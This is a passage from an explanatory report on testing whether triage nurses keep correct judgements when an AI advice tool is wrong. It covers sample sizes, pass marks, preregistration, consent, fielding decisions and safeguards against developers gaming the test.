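Suppose the hospital wants evidence that relative self-reliance is above 0.70, and expects it to be 0.80. That expectation has some support. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, and found that people kept a right first answer against wrong advice in 80% of cases. The required number of opportunities, meaning cases in which the nurse is first right and the advice is wrong, is

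$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.70\times 0.30}+0.842\sqrt{0.80\times 0.20}}{0.80-0.70}\right)^2\approx 119$$

The 1.645 keeps the chance of passing a tool to 5% or less if its users' true score is only 0.70. The 0.842 makes that chance 80% if their true score is 0.80.

The formula assumes independent decisions. With five opportunities per nurse and a correlation of 0.1 between the same nurse's decisions, the test needs $1+(5-1)\times 0.1=1.4$ times as many opportunities, a factor called the design effect. The total is then about 167 opportunities, or 34 nurses, in the two-stage group.

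The plan gives each nurse 140 patients so that about five will be patients on whom the nurse is right at first and the advice is wrong. At an error rate of 5%, the advice will be wrong for seven of the 140. If nurses are right at first on 70% of those seven, each will have about five such patients.

A correlation of 0.1 is optimistic. Sivaraman and colleagues allowed for 0.1 to 0.4 when they planned their experiment. The two-stage group needs 43 nurses at 0.2 and 62 at 0.4. The plan uses 62 nurses in each of the three groups, 186 in all, and takes about 1,300 hours of their time.

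Even this doesn't guarantee a firm answer for every working condition. Each nurse meets fewer than two errors per block, so showing that self-reliance exceeds 0.70 in each of the four blocks would take about 100 nurses in the two-stage group, even at a correlation of 0.1. A hospital that worries mainly about the evening rush could run the whole session under those conditions instead, but the results wouldn't cover quiet mornings.

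### Checking the two-stage result

Only the two-stage group provides a direct measure of relative self-reliance, but answering first may make its members more careful than they would be at work. The other two groups allow a rough check, if one assumes, as Berger and colleagues do in their model, that people never abandon an answer that the advice supports. Let $h_w$ be the no-tool group's accuracy on the patients for whom the tool is wrong, and $h_r$ its accuracy on the rest. With $s$ and $r$ as the product group's accuracy after wrong and right advice, the implied values are

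$$\text{self-reliance}\approx\frac{s}{h_w}\qquad\qquad\text{AI reliance}\approx\frac{r-h_r}{1-h_r}$$

Suppose the no-tool group is right on 70% of the patients for whom the tool is wrong, and the product group on 50%. The implied self-reliance is 0.50/0.70, or 0.71. If the two-stage group scored 0.80, answering first has probably inflated its result. With 62 nurses per group and a correlation of 0.1, the implied figure is uncertain by about ten points either way, so testers can use it to question the two-stage result but not to replace it.

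If the gap is large, the hospital could ask for a version that requires a first answer, but that would be a different product and would need its own test.

### Setting the pass marks

A high self-reliance score isn't enough, because it can come from plain stubbornness. The people in Berger and colleagues' datasets, for example, switched to right advice only 34% of the time. The plan therefore has three pass marks, and the tool must meet all of them:

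| Pass mark | Group | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Relative self-reliance is above 0.70 | Two-stage | Approving a tool whose users give in to its errors |
| Relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance add up to more than 1 | Two-stage | Rewarding users who treat good and bad advice alike |
| Nurses send no more than five percentage points fewer urgent patients straight to a doctor | Product, compared with no tool | Approving a tool that makes care worse |

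The five points in the bottom row are a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that the hospital will accept. To pass, the tool needs a confidence interval that rules out a larger loss. Without a margin, a developer could cite "no significant difference" between the groups, a result that a small enough test will nearly always produce. Suppose nurses send 90% of urgent patients straight in without the tool and 89% with it. With 62 nurses in each group, the data would be compatible with a true loss of up to about four points, so the tool passes. With 20 in each group, the data would be compatible with a loss of nearly seven points, so the tool fails.

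Choosing the margin is partly an ethical decision. In a department that sees 5,000 urgent patients a year, a five-point loss would leave 250 more of them waiting, which many hospitals would consider too many. But reducing the margin to two points would require about 370 nurses in each group, so a simulation of affordable size can't rule out a small but serious harm.

The self-reliance mark is also easier to discuss as a number of patients. If the department sees 50,000 people a year and the tool is wrong about 2,500 of them (5%), nurses would at first be right about 1,750 of those. They would abandon 525 of these right decisions a year at a self-reliance of 0.70, and 350 at 0.80.

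People who will have to answer for the harm and who gain nothing from a sale should set the marks. In a hospital, that could be the patient safety committee, with triage nurses and a patient among its members. The developer can comment but shouldn't vote. In the armed forces, an independent test office could set the marks with advice from commanders and lawyers. *Defense Business Systems (DBS)*, guidance from the Pentagon's acquisition university (DAU), offers a partial precedent. It recommends that the testing director approve the level of testing and the test strategy for business software under the director's oversight.

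Neither field has a ready-made pass mark. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) has a working group on a standard for testing people and AI together, but according to HFES's *Proposed Standard*, the group has so far worked mainly on an outline and general approach.

### Why a single score would mislead

Averaging the results into one number for buyers to compare can hide a serious weakness. Suppose nurses score 90 out of 100 for forming their own view, 45 for catching errors, 88 for considering other options, 85 for coping with time pressure and 92 for working alone. The average is a respectable 80, even though the nurses miss more than half of the tool's errors.

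Each additional compulsory mark makes a good tool more likely to fail. If a good tool has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 33% chance of passing them all. The plan therefore has three compulsory marks and treats the remaining measures as diagnostic. With 62 nurses per group, a good tool can easily meet the first two marks. Its chance of passing all three is nearly 80% if the within-nurse correlation is 0.1 and the assumptions above hold.

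### Fixing the rules in advance

Before the first nurse starts, testers should preregister the plan, which means filing a dated copy that they can't later change. It should contain the pass marks, the main analysis, the reasons for excluding a participant and what the testers will do if the result is unclear. Testers in a secret military programme can file their copy with an independent office instead of publishing it.

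*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, a 2025 experiment, shows how to deal with an unclear result. The researchers preregistered a sample of 200 people and a rule for adding 100 more if the evidence was inconclusive. It was, so they continued to 300. Without such a rule, testers may be tempted to add users only when the tool has failed. If they test at the 5% level halfway through and again at the end, the chance of passing a bad tool rises to about 8%. A preregistered plan can allow for this by using a stricter threshold for each test.

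### Consent, deception and orders to take part

This test puts no patients at risk because the cases come from archived records, but the nurses are subjects of an experiment that deliberately misleads them. American federal rules define research as a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A test that a hospital runs only to decide whether to buy a tool may fall outside this definition, while one that it also wants to use to publish a finding about nurses and AI probably falls within it. An ethics committee should see the plan in either case, since the nurses face the same deception. The University of Pittsburgh's committee approved the sepsis experiment.

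Testers can't tell nurses which advice is wrong, but they can obtain honest consent by stating on the form that some of it may be wrong, that different groups will see different screens, and that they will explain the details afterwards. The physicians in the sepsis experiment didn't know about the other formats. Under the American rules, an ethics committee can approve leaving out information only if the risk is minimal, the research would otherwise be impracticable and the omission doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare. Researchers must also supply the missing information later where appropriate.

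Testers should explain the seven errors to each nurse the same day and give the right answers, so that nobody returns to work with false beliefs about chest pain or how often the tool fails. They should also offer each nurse the chance to withdraw her data.

Employees may find it hard to refuse a test that their manager supports. Someone outside their line of management should recruit them, the hospital should pay for their time, and managers should never learn who declined or how anyone scored. Individual scores would be nearly useless for appraisal anyway, because a nurse who keeps 80% of her right answers on average will keep three or fewer out of five about a quarter of the time.

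Soldiers have even less freedom to refuse. A commander can order an analyst to attend an operational test, but can't consent to research on her behalf. The Pentagon's rules on human subjects bar superiors from influencing a subordinate's decision to take part, and from being in the room while researchers recruit their unit. Federal law also generally requires consent before the Pentagon can spend money on research that uses a person as an experimental subject.

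Whether a military test counts as research depends on its purpose. The federal rules exclude authorised operational activities that support defence missions, so a test done only to decide whether a brigade should receive a tool will usually fall outside them. If scientists randomly assign the same analysts to groups to learn how people respond to AI advice in general, they are doing research, even if the brigade also uses the results. An official with no stake in the programme should settle the question before the test, because a programme manager under time pressure has a reason to classify the test as operational. If analysts attend under orders, the testers should still keep their scores from commanders and tell the analysts which advice was wrong.

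### What would stop, restrict or delay fielding

The hospital should agree in advance what it will do with each kind of result:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The whole confidence interval for missed urgent patients lies beyond the five-point margin | Stop, redesign the tool and test it again |
| Nurses meet the marks overall but catch far fewer errors when they are busy and hurried | Restrict the tool to quiet shifts until a larger test covers busy ones |
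| Self-reliance is 0.74, but the data are compatible with 0.69 | Delay, and add nurses under the preregistered rule |
| Accuracy falls sharply when the tool goes offline | Delay until the hospital has practised for an outage |
| The developer changes the model or the screen after the test | Delay until a retest covers the change |

The result in the third row is inconclusive. It doesn't prove that the tool is dangerous, but the hospital shouldn't deploy the tool just because 0.74 is above 0.70.

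The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook allows for similar decisions, such as giving a tool a narrower role after a poor result. CDAO suggests that test teams ask whether they have clear indicators for retiring a capability. For the triage tool, one indicator could be a drop in unaided accuracy in a later test.

A tool that doesn't work well for giving advice may still be useful in another role. Berger and colleagues used existing data to calculate what would happen if a person and an AI decided independently and a second person settled their disagreements. This arrangement was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than AI advice across the ten datasets. A hospital whose nurses judge well alone but defer too readily to the flags could consider it. If the disagreement rates were similar, a second nurse would have to review between a fifth and a half of the patients.

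The arrangement works less well when the AI is wrong. When the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the second person sided with the first in only 47% of cases, whereas people who received the advice themselves kept their right answer in 80%. Independent decisions were still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. The arrangement would give less protection to a hospital that expects its tool to deteriorate, or to an army whose enemy is trying to deceive it.

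### How a developer could game the test

A developer could raise measured self-reliance without improving anyone's judgement by choosing easy patients for the test. The measure counts only cases in which the nurse was right at first, and she is unlikely to abandon an answer she is sure of. An independent tester should therefore draw the cases at random from recent patients, then check how confident the no-tool group was about them.

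The developer could also make the planted errors too easy to catch, either by supplying mistakes that anybody would notice or by leaving a clue on the screen, such as a slightly different typeface or an unusually low confidence score. Testers can check for clues by asking a few people with no medical training to pick out the wrong advice from the screen alone. If they do better than chance, something other than medical knowledge is giving the errors away.

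Careless work can make the non-inferiority comparison easier to pass. In most experiments it makes an effect harder to show, but here the developer wants to show that two groups are nearly the same. If nurses in the product group ignore the flags, or tired nurses in both groups click through at random, the groups' results will become more similar. Testers should record whether nurses opened the patients' notes, and should declare the comparison invalid if the no-tool group does much worse than nurses ordinarily do.

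The software could also behave differently in the test than on the ward. A developer might add warnings that it plans to remove later because customers find them annoying, or set the threshold for a flag lower than it will be on the ward. To prevent this, the tester keeps a sealed copy of the tested version, and the hospital compares it with what the developer installs.

The simplest trick for a developer is to repeat the test and report only the success. A tool whose users truly score 0.70 has a 5% chance of meeting the self-reliance mark by luck in one attempt, and a 23% chance of meeting it at least once in five. Buyers should ask for a list of every user test the developer has started, including the ones it abandoned.
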